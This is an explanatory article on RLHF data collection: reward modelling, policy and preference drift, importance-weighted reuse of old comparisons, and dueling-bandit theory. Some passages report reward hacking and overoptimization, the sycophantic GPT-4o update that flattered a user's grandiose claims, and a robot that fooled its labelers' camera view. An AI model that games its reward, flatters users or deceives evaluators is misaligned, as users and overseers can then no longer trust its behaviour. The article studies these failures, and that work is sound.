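# Choosing which human comparisons to request as the policy changes during RLHF

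## How human comparisons train a model, and what changes during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and an algorithm turns many thousands of these picks into a training signal. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training procedure most later systems adapt. The judgments cost money, and the model keeps changing while people make them, so the developer has to keep deciding which judgments are worth buying.

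### One round of training

Training starts from the reference policy, a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy starts out identical to the reference policy.

A round begins with a set of prompts. A model generates two responses to each prompt, and a person chooses the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up a comparison, or query. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives a real example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.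 The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

The comparisons then train a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced, so that it outputs one number: a score $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

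Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether both responses to a prompt are bad.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. With $y^w$ for the winner and $y^l$ for the loser of each of $n$ comparisons, the loss is

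$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^w) - r(x_i, y_i^l)\big)$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point lower.

People take no part in the last step. The policy generates responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective has a brake built in:

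$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, in units called nats. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference policy to give some response, that response contributes about 3 nats, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it has to score 0.3 points higher to offset the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model's scores can be trusted only near the responses that people compared. It slows the policy's movement but does not stop it, since the policy has to move to learn anything.

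Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and solves it for the reward, which equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### What someone has to decide, and a budget to decide it with

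Once the policy has changed, the team can collect more comparisons and repeat the process. Each time, they choose the prompts, the model that generates the responses, which two responses to show, and how many pairs to collect now rather than later. The available responses form the candidate pool, and the selection rule is the procedure that picks pairs from it.

Teams make these choices even when they give them little thought. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for instance, used responses from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, while some used responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also had labelers rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily in what they teach the reward model, so the number of pairs can overstate how much information a team has collected.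 When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs in one batch fixed this.

A team with a labeling budget of 20,000 comparisons would pay roughly $20,000 to $200,000 for them, based on Nathan Lambert's estimate in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that a human comparison in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. This budget is modest compared with InstructGPT's reward-model data, which covered 33,000 training prompts with six or more pairs each, implying something like 200,000 pairs. The labels will also be noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, and at that rate a second person judging all 20,000 pairs would disagree with the first on about 5,500 of them.

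The team could buy all its comparisons before training starts, or buy 5,000 in each of four rounds. Vendors' schedules may limit this choice. Vendors typically deliver in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, according to Lambert, and they book their workforces weeks ahead, so a team that decides it wants its labels later cannot always postpone them.

### Policy drift and preference drift

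The timing of comparisons matters because of policy drift, the change in the policy's distribution of responses during training. Suppose the reference policy answers health questions in one short paragraph, and the team spends its first 5,000 comparisons on such paragraphs. Three updates later, the policy writes a page with headings and bullet points. The old labels are still correct for the short paragraphs, but they provide very little information about which of two long, formatted pages is better. The reward model now has to score such pages thousands of times an hour.

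Preference drift is a change in what the labelers themselves prefer. In the PRISM comparison, a labeler who saw the same two answers in 2017 should have picked the other one, because Zuma was president until February 2018. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, model this drift by replacing $r(x, y)$ with a time-dependent reward $r(x, y, t)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. They list new information, a change in who is labeling, and social influence as causes, and they correct for drift by giving older comparisons less weight. The drift they test on is mostly artificial. In some experiments they label part of a dataset with one reward model and the rest with another, switching suddenly or gradually, which tests the correction but doesn't show how fast real preferences change.

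Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from preferences, lists changing tastes (preference drift) and improving model responses (policy drift) as ways the same stationarity assumption can fail, but they require different labels. After policy drift, the team needs labels on new responses, while after preference drift it needs people to judge the old responses again because the old labels are now wrong. Over a six-week project, policy drift is certain because training is meant to change the policy. Preference drift in the wider public is probably small over that time, but labelers get used to the task, and earlier examples affect how they judge later ones.

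### What the reward model does not know, and what the policy does with it

Suppose the reward model gives two responses equal scores, and so predicts a 50–50 split. There are two very different ways to arrive there.

A reward model can be uncertain about a comparison for two reasons. The first is too little data, which is called epistemic uncertainty and can be removed with more labels. If the first 5,000 comparisons include no computer code, for example, the model's scores for two competing functions are guesses, and a few hundred comparisons of code would improve them. The second is variation in people's answers, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants who judged the same 75 pairs again after three days favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. More labels would measure the split more precisely but would not make the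 next answer easier to predict. A budget of 20,000 comparisons should go toward reducing epistemic uncertainty, but it is hard to tell the two kinds apart from the reward model's output alone.

Errors in the reward model matter more than errors in an ordinary classifier because the policy update searches for them. Overoptimization is the result one sees on a graph: the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as people judge it stalls or falls. Lambert describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers who split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples its score was still going up, but the second model's score had stopped following. (The second model is a proxy for people too, so this shows that the gains were specific to one reward model, and only indirectly that people would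 have disliked the responses.)

Reading the responses can reveal reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through features that do not reflect what people want. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that when a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", it called this incredibly powerful. Lambert attributes this sort of behaviour to comparisons, which can put too much weight on sounding supportive and too little on being right.

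### Three families of selection rule

Uncertainty-based selection picks the pairs for which a single reward model's predictions are least certain, or those whose labels should add the most information to the model. Disagreement-based selection keeps several plausible reward models (an ensemble) and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ. Coverage-based selection picks pairs so that the labeled responses together span the ones that matter for the current or target policy.

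The baseline for all three is to draw pairs at random from the same candidate pool. Random selection needs no extra computation, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that it has sometimes done surprisingly well. The survey also explains that reducing uncertainty is not enough on its own here, because a rule that tries to learn the reward equally well everywhere will use labels on responses that the policy never gives. This is why there is interest in on-policy responses, which are those the current policy generates.

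### Why most experiments replace the people

Comparing random choice with one rule from each family, with five repetitions to average out luck, takes 400,000 labels at the example budget. Human labels would cost at least $400,000. Labels from a language model would cost less than $4,000, since Lambert puts an AI label at under a cent. Most experiments therefore replace people with a simulated labeler, either a larger reward model or a language model. A reward model can also score every response at every stage of training, not just the pairs people were paid to compare, so the researcher can watch overoptimization happen.

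Using a program in place of human labelers leaves out much of what makes human labels difficult. A program doesn't tire, for example, so it judges its 20,000th pair exactly as it judged its first. Kaufmann and colleagues review evidence that people's effort varies as they get tired or bored, and that the order of the questions affects their answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that such changes may also push labels in a consistent direction and carry over into the reward model, but it presents this as something to audit for, not as an established effect.

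Researchers can add noise to a simulated labeler, for example by making 10% of its answers random, but real inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out across annotators. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing datasets. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, far more than if the inconsistency had cancelled out. Their argument applies most to value-laden questions, and they accept that people probably hold stable preferences between a clearly better and a clearly worse response.

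People can also be fooled. They tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, because checking facts takes outside help. In an early robotics experiment recounted by Kaufmann and colleagues, the robot learned behaviour that looked right only from the labelers' camera angle. A simulated labeler cannot be fooled in this way, even if it is biased, because the experiment defines quality by its score. Such an experiment can show the policy exploiting the gap between the reward model and the labeler, but it cannot show the gap between the labeler and what people want, which can be wide. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language-model judge predicted people's clear preferences 59.6% of the time, and off-the-shelf reward models averaged 58.8%. The task was unusually hard for outsiders, since it depended on how people wanted an assistant to use their personal information.

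This matters for selection rules in particular because many of them favor close calls. In the same repeat test, people who had first called one response much better stuck with it 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it slightly better. The second figure comes from only 29 comparisons, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though its direction is unsurprising. A simulated labeler that always picks the higher-scoring response, or that errs at a constant rate, answers close calls as reliably as easy ones. One that draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula is more realistic because it errs more often on close calls, but it still leaves out fatigue and the influence of a confident tone. Part of a rule's advantage over random selection in such an experiment may therefore come from questions that real people would have answered badly.

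## Deciding whether old comparisons can be reused

Suppose the team has used 5,000 of its 20,000 comparisons on the reference policy's responses, and training has since changed the policy. The team can keep its current reward model, retrain it on the same labels in a way that accounts for the drift, or pay people for new comparisons. Only new comparisons use up the labeling budget, so the other two options are worth considering first. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) recommended collecting feedback throughout training, because agents in early experiments had learned to exploit reward models that nobody updated. This is sensible advice for a team with labels to spare, but it doesn't specify how quickly a set of comparisons becomes outdated.

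### Why the best fit moves with the policy

A reward model trained on old comparisons can become a worse guide as the policy changes, even though the labels are still correct. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives an explanation that applies even with unlimited data.

They assume that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. Training then finds the parameters that fit best where the data lie. Suppose people like health answers more as they grow toward 200 words and less beyond that, while the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its word count by a constant. The best constant is positive for answers of 50 to 150 words and negative for answers of 300 to 500 words. A million more comparisons of short answers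 would determine the positive constant very precisely, but the reward model would still rank the long answers backwards.

In general, let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the expected loss on pairs from the reference policy and $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}$ the expected loss on pairs from the current one. With unlimited old data, training finds $\theta^{\circ}$, but the policy update needs $\theta^{*}$:

$$\theta^{\circ} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\theta), \qquad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^{\circ}) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^{*})$$

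The inequality follows from the definition of $\theta^{*}$, and the two sides are typically equal only at the first update, when the policies are identical. After that, the policy learns from the wrong scores and may settle on the wrong behavior. The size of the gap depends on how badly the reward model is misspecified, which the argument doesn't determine. Statisticians call this problem covariate shift under misspecification. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, as in policy drift without preference drift.

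*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) demonstrates the same weakness in DPO with an example small enough to check by hand. A policy chooses among three responses, and its single parameter can raise the probability of the second-best response only by lowering that of the best. If most comparisons pit the second-best response against the worst, people rightly favor the second-best, so DPO raises its probability and makes the best response rarer. The policy's average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If most comparisons involve the best response, DPO moves the parameter the other way. A selection rule that favors certain pairs can therefore distort the fit before the policy has moved.

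Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to a large reward model. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that if a model can represent the truth, ordinary training on the old data is optimal up to a constant factor. They suggest that modern models are flexible enough to nearly meet this condition. Even then, the error grows when the old data carry little information about what matters in the new setting. So old comparisons can fail because the reward model gave up accuracy where it is now needed, which reweighting the same data may fix, or because they don't cover what now matters, which requires new labels.

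### Weighting each old comparison

Importance weighting counts each old comparison in proportion to how much more likely it has become. Under the current policy, the probability of drawing prompt $x$, getting these two responses and having a person choose $y^w$ is

$$P(x)\,\pi(y^w \mid x)\,\pi(y^l \mid x)\,P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x)$$

Under the reference policy it is the same product with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of $\pi$. Dividing one by the other cancels the prompt's probability and the person's choice, and leaves the weight:

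$$w = \frac{\pi(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is 5 times as likely as the reference policy to give one response and half as likely to give the other, the comparison gets a weight of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight makes the average equal, in expectation, to the loss on the current policy's own pairs, without requiring new labels.

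The cancellation requires that people's preferences and the mix of prompts have not changed. The team also has to know how likely the original model was to give each response, which is a problem for data that came from someone else's model. Weighted Preference Optimization, an earlier method for DPO, uses only the current policy's probabilities, but Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the original model gave every response the same probability. The formula also assumes that the team drew both responses independently. If a selection rule picked the pair from a larger candidate pool, the denominator has to include the rule's probability of picking it. No weight can make up for pairs that the rule would never pick.

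### The price in usable comparisons

A few very large weights can drown out the rest of the data. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, discuss the usual way to measure this, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one comparison has a weight of 10 and four others each have a weight of 1, the five have an effective sample size of about 1.9. With many comparisons, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is roughly $n$ divided by the average squared weight, because the weights average 1.

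To illustrate how fast the usable share of comparisons falls as the policy moves, assume that $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is Gaussian with variance $s^2$ across the reference policy's responses. The ratios must average 1, so the mean log-ratio is $-s^2/2$ and the KL divergence is $s^2/2$. The average squared ratio is then $\exp(s^2)$, or $\exp(2\,\mathrm{KL})$. A comparison's weight is the product of two independent ratios, so its average squared weight is $\exp(4\,\mathrm{KL})$, and the usable share is $\exp(-4\,\mathrm{KL})$.

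| KL divergence from the reference policy | Usable share | Worth of 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 67% | about 13,400 |
| 0.25 nats | 37% | about 7,360 |
| 0.5 nats | 14% | about 2,710 |
| 1 nat | 1.8% | about 370 |
| 2 nats | 0.03% | about 7 |

Real log-ratios need not be Gaussian, so the table is only a guide to how fast the decline happens and can't predict it for a particular model. The table also shows only how much of the old data remains usable under exact weighting. A reward model that generalizes well can still learn from comparisons whose weights are close to zero.

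Even by a less pessimistic result, old comparisons can be reused only if the policy has changed little. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that under fairly general conditions the number of samples needed is about the exponential of the KL divergence, and that estimates quickly become unreliable with fewer. A pair of responses has twice the divergence of a single response, so 20,000 comparisons are enough only up to about 5 nats per response, where the number needed is about $\exp(10)$, or 22,000. Language models easily move that far because the divergence adds up over a response. A shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over 300 tokens. Some of Ackermann and colleagues' policies ended up roughly 80 nats from where they started.

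For this reason, practical methods flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, where $\eta = 1$ is full correction and $\eta = 0$ is ordinary training. Flattening brings back some of the bias that weighting was meant to remove, but it keeps most of the data in use. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound reflects this trade-off because it grows in proportion to the largest weight. They also replaced the denominator of the weights with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current probability, which caps the weights at 10 before flattening.

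They chose $\eta = 0.001$, which makes the weights nearly equal. The maximum weight of 10 becomes 1.002, and a comparison that has become $e^{200}$ times less likely still gets a weight of 0.82. In effect, their method mildly discounts the comparisons that the current policy is least likely to produce.

### What retraining on the same labels achieved

Ideally the reward model would be retrained after every policy update, but that would take far too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead train the policy for $k$ updates, compute the weights, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, then repeat. Each time, they also move the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, reasoning that the new reward model is most accurate there. In the language-model experiments, they retrained after every 100,000 training samples. Retraining more often gave worse results,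 possibly because the part of the algorithm that predicts future reward needs time to adjust to each new reward model.

The simulated labeler was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that always picked the response it scored higher. It labeled 278,496 pairs, about 14 times the example budget. Most of the reward models trained on its labels had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, which makes misspecification likely. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table gives the share of prompts on which the simulated labeler preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference answer. "Standard RLHF" means PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this step, except for the 6.9B model, which used a variant called GRPO. The last column shows results after two rounds of weighted retraining.

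| Task and model | Before RLHF | DPO | Standard RLHF | With weighted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

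The gains on summaries are large, but those on chat are only 3 or 4 points. The first row averages three repetitions; the others are single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, did the labeling and judging, the summary win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining twice added less than two hours to a nine-hour run.

It is much less clear that the weights produced these gains. In a single-run test on Pythia 1B, standard RLHF reached a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, about 8 of the 12 points gained by the full method, which reached 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. When $\eta$ varied from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% with no visible trend, so differences of a few points may be noise.

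In a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) again trained Pythia 1B on summaries with the same simulated labeler. Moving the KL reference repeatedly, with no reweighting, raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, more than the weighted method had achieved. But it made no difference on Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.5% against 82.0%), where weighted retraining had gained 9 points. The two papers used different training algorithms for these models, so the comparison is loose. Old comparisons can evidently support much more training than the standard procedure gets out of them, but the weights are probably the smaller part of the reason.

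Importance weights may also have little effect in large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights affect a deep network early in training, but that their effect fades with repeated passes over the same data if the network can separate the training examples. This should be less of a problem for a reward model that sees each comparison only once.

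### Old responses that resemble none of the new ones

A language model gives every possible response some probability above zero, so the weights are always defined in theory. But they are little help to the team whose 5,000 comparisons cover one-paragraph health answers and whose policy now writes formatted pages. Weighting can make some comparisons of short paragraphs count more than others, but it cannot add human judgments about headings.

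Effective sample size can miss this failure. If all 5,000 pairs of paragraphs have become about equally unlikely, their weights are about equal, and the formula returns a number close to 5,000. The team should therefore also check that the average raw weight, before any flattening, is near 1. An average of 0.0001 means the old responses cover almost nothing of what the policy now writes.

Instead of weighting, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during training. In its RLHF experiment, this sped up learning and led to higher true reward than a fixed reward model did. But this adaptation assumes that whatever made the old responses good also makes the new ones good. If only the new responses use bullet points, finding out whether people like bullet points requires new comparisons.

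### Signs that the team needs new labels

The most direct test is to have people judge a small batch of on-policy pairs and count how often the reward model ranks them the same way. A coarser check compares whole versions of the policy. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot that went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Before its public launch, the developers measured how often annotators preferred a new version's responses to those of the previous version, and how often the reward model scored the new version's responses higher. Both figures stayed above 50%, so the two measures agreed at least on the direction of change. If the reward model clearly favors a new version and people do not, the old labels are probably no longer a good guide.

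Low accuracy alone doesn't prove that the old labels are stale. As a policy improves, its two responses to a prompt may become closer in quality, and then people also disagree about which is better. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and a reward model with 70% accuracy on labels like these may have little left to learn. A better test is to train the reward model on half of the fresh batch and measure whether its accuracy on the other half goes up.

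In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers collected test comparisons at a steady rate during training. They could later add these to the reward model's training data, since each was needed only to evaluate the policy at that time. They found that fresh comparisons mattered for summarization but not for simpler style tasks, so whether old comparisons can be reused depends on the task as well as on how far the policy has moved since they were collected.

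The result also depends on when the test is run. In the 2026 follow-up, Ackermann and colleagues measured the reward model's loss on newly labeled samples from the current policy. In each stage of training, the loss fell once the reward had leveled off, even though the reward model had not changed. A test run while the reward is climbing steeply may therefore make the old labels look worse than they will at the end of the round.

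KL divergence needs no labels, so the team can monitor it continuously. A rising value is a reason to run the test, but it doesn't prove that the old comparisons are unusable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 of a policy's own answers per run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, even as the answers changed. The runs were short and the questions had right answers, but the result shows that a reward can keep tracking accuracy as the policy changes. A low KL divergence can also mislead. If a trick that the reference policy used in 1 of 22,000 responses starts appearing in 2% of the current policy's responses, the divergence rises by only about 0.1 nats.

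A sudden jump in reward is a more urgent warning. *Cooper* (2025) reports a run on mathematics problems in which a fixed reward model's scores jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on a separate test fell from 58% to below 52%. The problem was visible immediately because there was an answer key. Summaries and health advice have no answer key, so a team that sees such a jump has to collect new comparisons to find out whether the policy has improved or is exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

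## What bandit theory says about comparisons that change over time

A team collecting new comparisons has to choose which pairs to label and how much weight to give older labels. Mathematicians have studied both decisions in a simpler problem called the dueling bandit. In the original bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a gambler learns which of several machines pays best by playing them. In the dueling version, the learner sees only which of two options a person preferred. Whether the results apply to RLHF depends on what is changing and what the learner is trying to minimize.

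### Options, winners and regret

The learner has $K$ options. At each step it picks two of them, and a person says which is better. A $K \times K$ table, the preference matrix, holds the probability $P(a,b)$ that option $a$ beats option $b$. The learner has to estimate these probabilities from wins and losses. The Bradley-Terry model fills in the table using one score per option, but the theory allows other models.

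The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every other option more than half the time. Some tables of win rates have no Condorcet winner, for instance when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Bradley-Terry scores rule out such cycles, so they always produce a winner unless two options tie for first place.

Regret measures how much worse the displayed options were than the winner $a^*$. Let $\delta(a,b) = P(a,b) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ be the margin by which $a$ beats $b$. If the learner shows $a_t$ and $b_t$ at step $t$, its total regret over $T$ steps is

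$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\delta(a^*, a_t) + \delta(a^*, b_t)}{2}$$

If the winner would beat one of the displayed options 70% of the time and the other 60% of the time, the step adds (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. A step can add at most 0.5, and it adds nothing only when the winner is shown against itself.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models by treating each prompt as a context and the possible responses as the options. The learner then looks for a policy that does well across prompts.

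### When the winner changes

The formula above assumes one fixed matrix. If preferences change, regret against any fixed option can hide a complete failure. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) shows this with two options, where option 1 always beats option 2 for the first half of the steps and always loses to it for the second half.

Suppose a learner compares option 1 with itself for all 20,000 steps. Its regret against option 1 is zero. Its regret against option 2 is also zero, because it gains 5,000 in the first half and loses 5,000 in the second, even though it uses the worse option for the last 10,000 steps.

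Dynamic regret replaces the fixed benchmark with $w_t$, the winner at step $t$, and takes the margins $\delta_t$ from the preference matrix of that step:

$$R_{\text{dyn}}(T) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, \delta_t(w_t, a_t) + \delta_t(w_t, b_t) \,\big]$$

The same learner now has a regret of 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, half the worst possible total.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, worked out how fast dynamic regret has to grow. They measure change in two ways. $S$ counts the switches from one preference matrix to another. $V$ is the total variation, which adds up the largest change in any entry of the matrix at each step:

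$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{a,b} \left| P_t(a,b) - P_{t-1}(a,b) \right|$$

A reversal from 0 to 1 adds 1 to $V$ whether it happens suddenly or over 1,000 small steps. The table gives the rates for $K = 10$ and $T = 20{,}000$ without constants and logarithms, so the numbers can be compared with each other but are not forecasts.

| What changes | Rate | Total regret | Average per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
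| Nothing | $\sqrt{KT}$ | about 450 | 0.022 |
| 9 switches ($S = 9$) | $\sqrt{SKT}$ | about 1,340 | 0.067 |
| Total variation of 5 ($V = 5$) | $V^{1/3} K^{1/3} T^{2/3}$ | about 2,710 | 0.136 |

An average of 0.022 means that the winner would beat the displayed options about 52% of the time, and an average of 0.136 means about 64%.

The second rate is what a learner pays if it starts afresh after every switch. A stretch of $T/S$ comparisons costs about $\sqrt{KT/S}$, and $S$ such stretches together cost $\sqrt{SKT}$. (Nine switches make ten stretches, but the rates ignore differences this small.)

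A similar argument explains the third rate. Suppose the learner starts afresh every $L$ comparisons and treats preferences as fixed in between. Learning then adds about $T\sqrt{K/L}$ to the total regret, and relying on slightly outdated answers adds about $VL$. As $L$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows, and they are equal when $L$ is about 540 in this example. A learner facing that much change should therefore base its decisions on roughly the last 540 of its 20,000 comparisons.

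Saha and Gupta also proved matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm achieves $\sqrt{SKT}$ only if it is given the right value of $S$ in advance. Otherwise, their bound grows in proportion to $S$ rather than $\sqrt{S}$, which raises it from 1,340 to about 4,020.

### Forgetting, restarting and ignoring small changes

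*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) distinguishes learners that adapt passively, by giving old observations less weight, from those that adapt actively, by testing for a change and starting again when they find one.

Saha and Gupta's algorithm is passive. It runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm, one for each side of the pair, and each copy keeps a weight for every option. In the standard version, an option that keeps losing ends up with a tiny share of the total weight and can take a very long time to recover if people later come to prefer it. The modified algorithm therefore gives every option a small share of the total weight after each step, so that no option's share becomes too small.

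Monitored Dueling Bandits, one of the algorithms that Kolpaczki and colleagues propose, actively checks for changes. It sets aside a fraction of its steps to compare all pairs in turn and keeps a window of recent results for each pair. If an option's wins in the first and second halves of a window differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm discards everything and restarts. Ten options make 45 pairs, so filling a 200-comparison window for each takes 9,000 comparisons, nearly half the example budget. Even then, a change of less than about 14 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

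Beat the Winner Reset, from the same paper, needs no windows. An incumbent faces one challenger at a time, and whichever first reaches a target number of wins becomes the next incumbent. The target rises while the same incumbent keeps winning and drops back when it loses. If the best option always wins at least 60% of its comparisons, the target is 67 wins in the first contest and 168 in an incumbent's tenth contest in a row. The user doesn't need to know how many changes there will be, but must supply a minimum winning margin.

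Many changes don't require a restart. If the second- and third-best options swap places at every step while the best one stays the same, $S$ is nearly 20,000, but the learner has no reason to respond. Kleine Buening and Saha count only changes of winner. Their algorithm eliminates options that lose too much, brings eliminated options back for trial periods at random times, and restarts once no good option remains. It needs no advance knowledge of how often the winner will change.

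*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) studies a stricter count, $L$, which ignores even some changes of winner. A shift is significant only once every option has had high regret over some stretch of time since the last significant shift. Regret over a stretch of $n$ steps is high if it reaches $\sqrt{Kn}$, where $K$ is the number of options. With 10 options and 1,000 steps, the threshold is 100, which an option reaches if the winner at each step would have beaten it 60% of the time on average. With the same 10 options, a reversal that lasts fewer than 40 steps can never count, because regret cannot accumulate fast enough.

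A learner can provably achieve regret of about $\sqrt{KLT}$ without knowing $L$, but only if preferences meet two conditions. Whenever $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, the margin of $a$ over $c$ must be at least as large as the larger of those margins and no larger than their sum. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy both conditions.

Without that structure, a learner can fail even when no significant shift occurs. In Suk and Agarwal's counterexample, a coin toss before each step decides whether option 1 is certain to beat option 3 or certain to lose to it. Option 2 is almost tied with both, so it is always safe. But averaged over the coin tosses, every comparison comes out 50–50, so the learner cannot tell which option is safe. In the worst case its regret is at least $T/8$, or 2,500 for the example budget.

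### Policy drift leaves the preference matrix unchanged

In all of these results, the options stay the same and people's answers change. Under policy drift, the team's own training changes how often the policy writes each option, but the probability that a person prefers a particular formatted page to a particular short paragraph is the same in week six as in week one. A project with policy drift and no preference drift therefore has $S = 0$ and $V = 0$ by the bandit definitions.

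Forgetting is therefore the wrong response to policy drift, because it discards valid labels. Old comparisons can become less useful, as the example of the health answers showed, but their usefulness depends on what they compare, not their age. Suppose the reference policy occasionally wrote a formatted page, and a labeler compared two such pages in the first week. If the current policy often writes formatted pages, that comparison is among the most relevant the team has, but a rule that discounts by age would give it the least weight. Importance weights would give it more weight as such pages became common.

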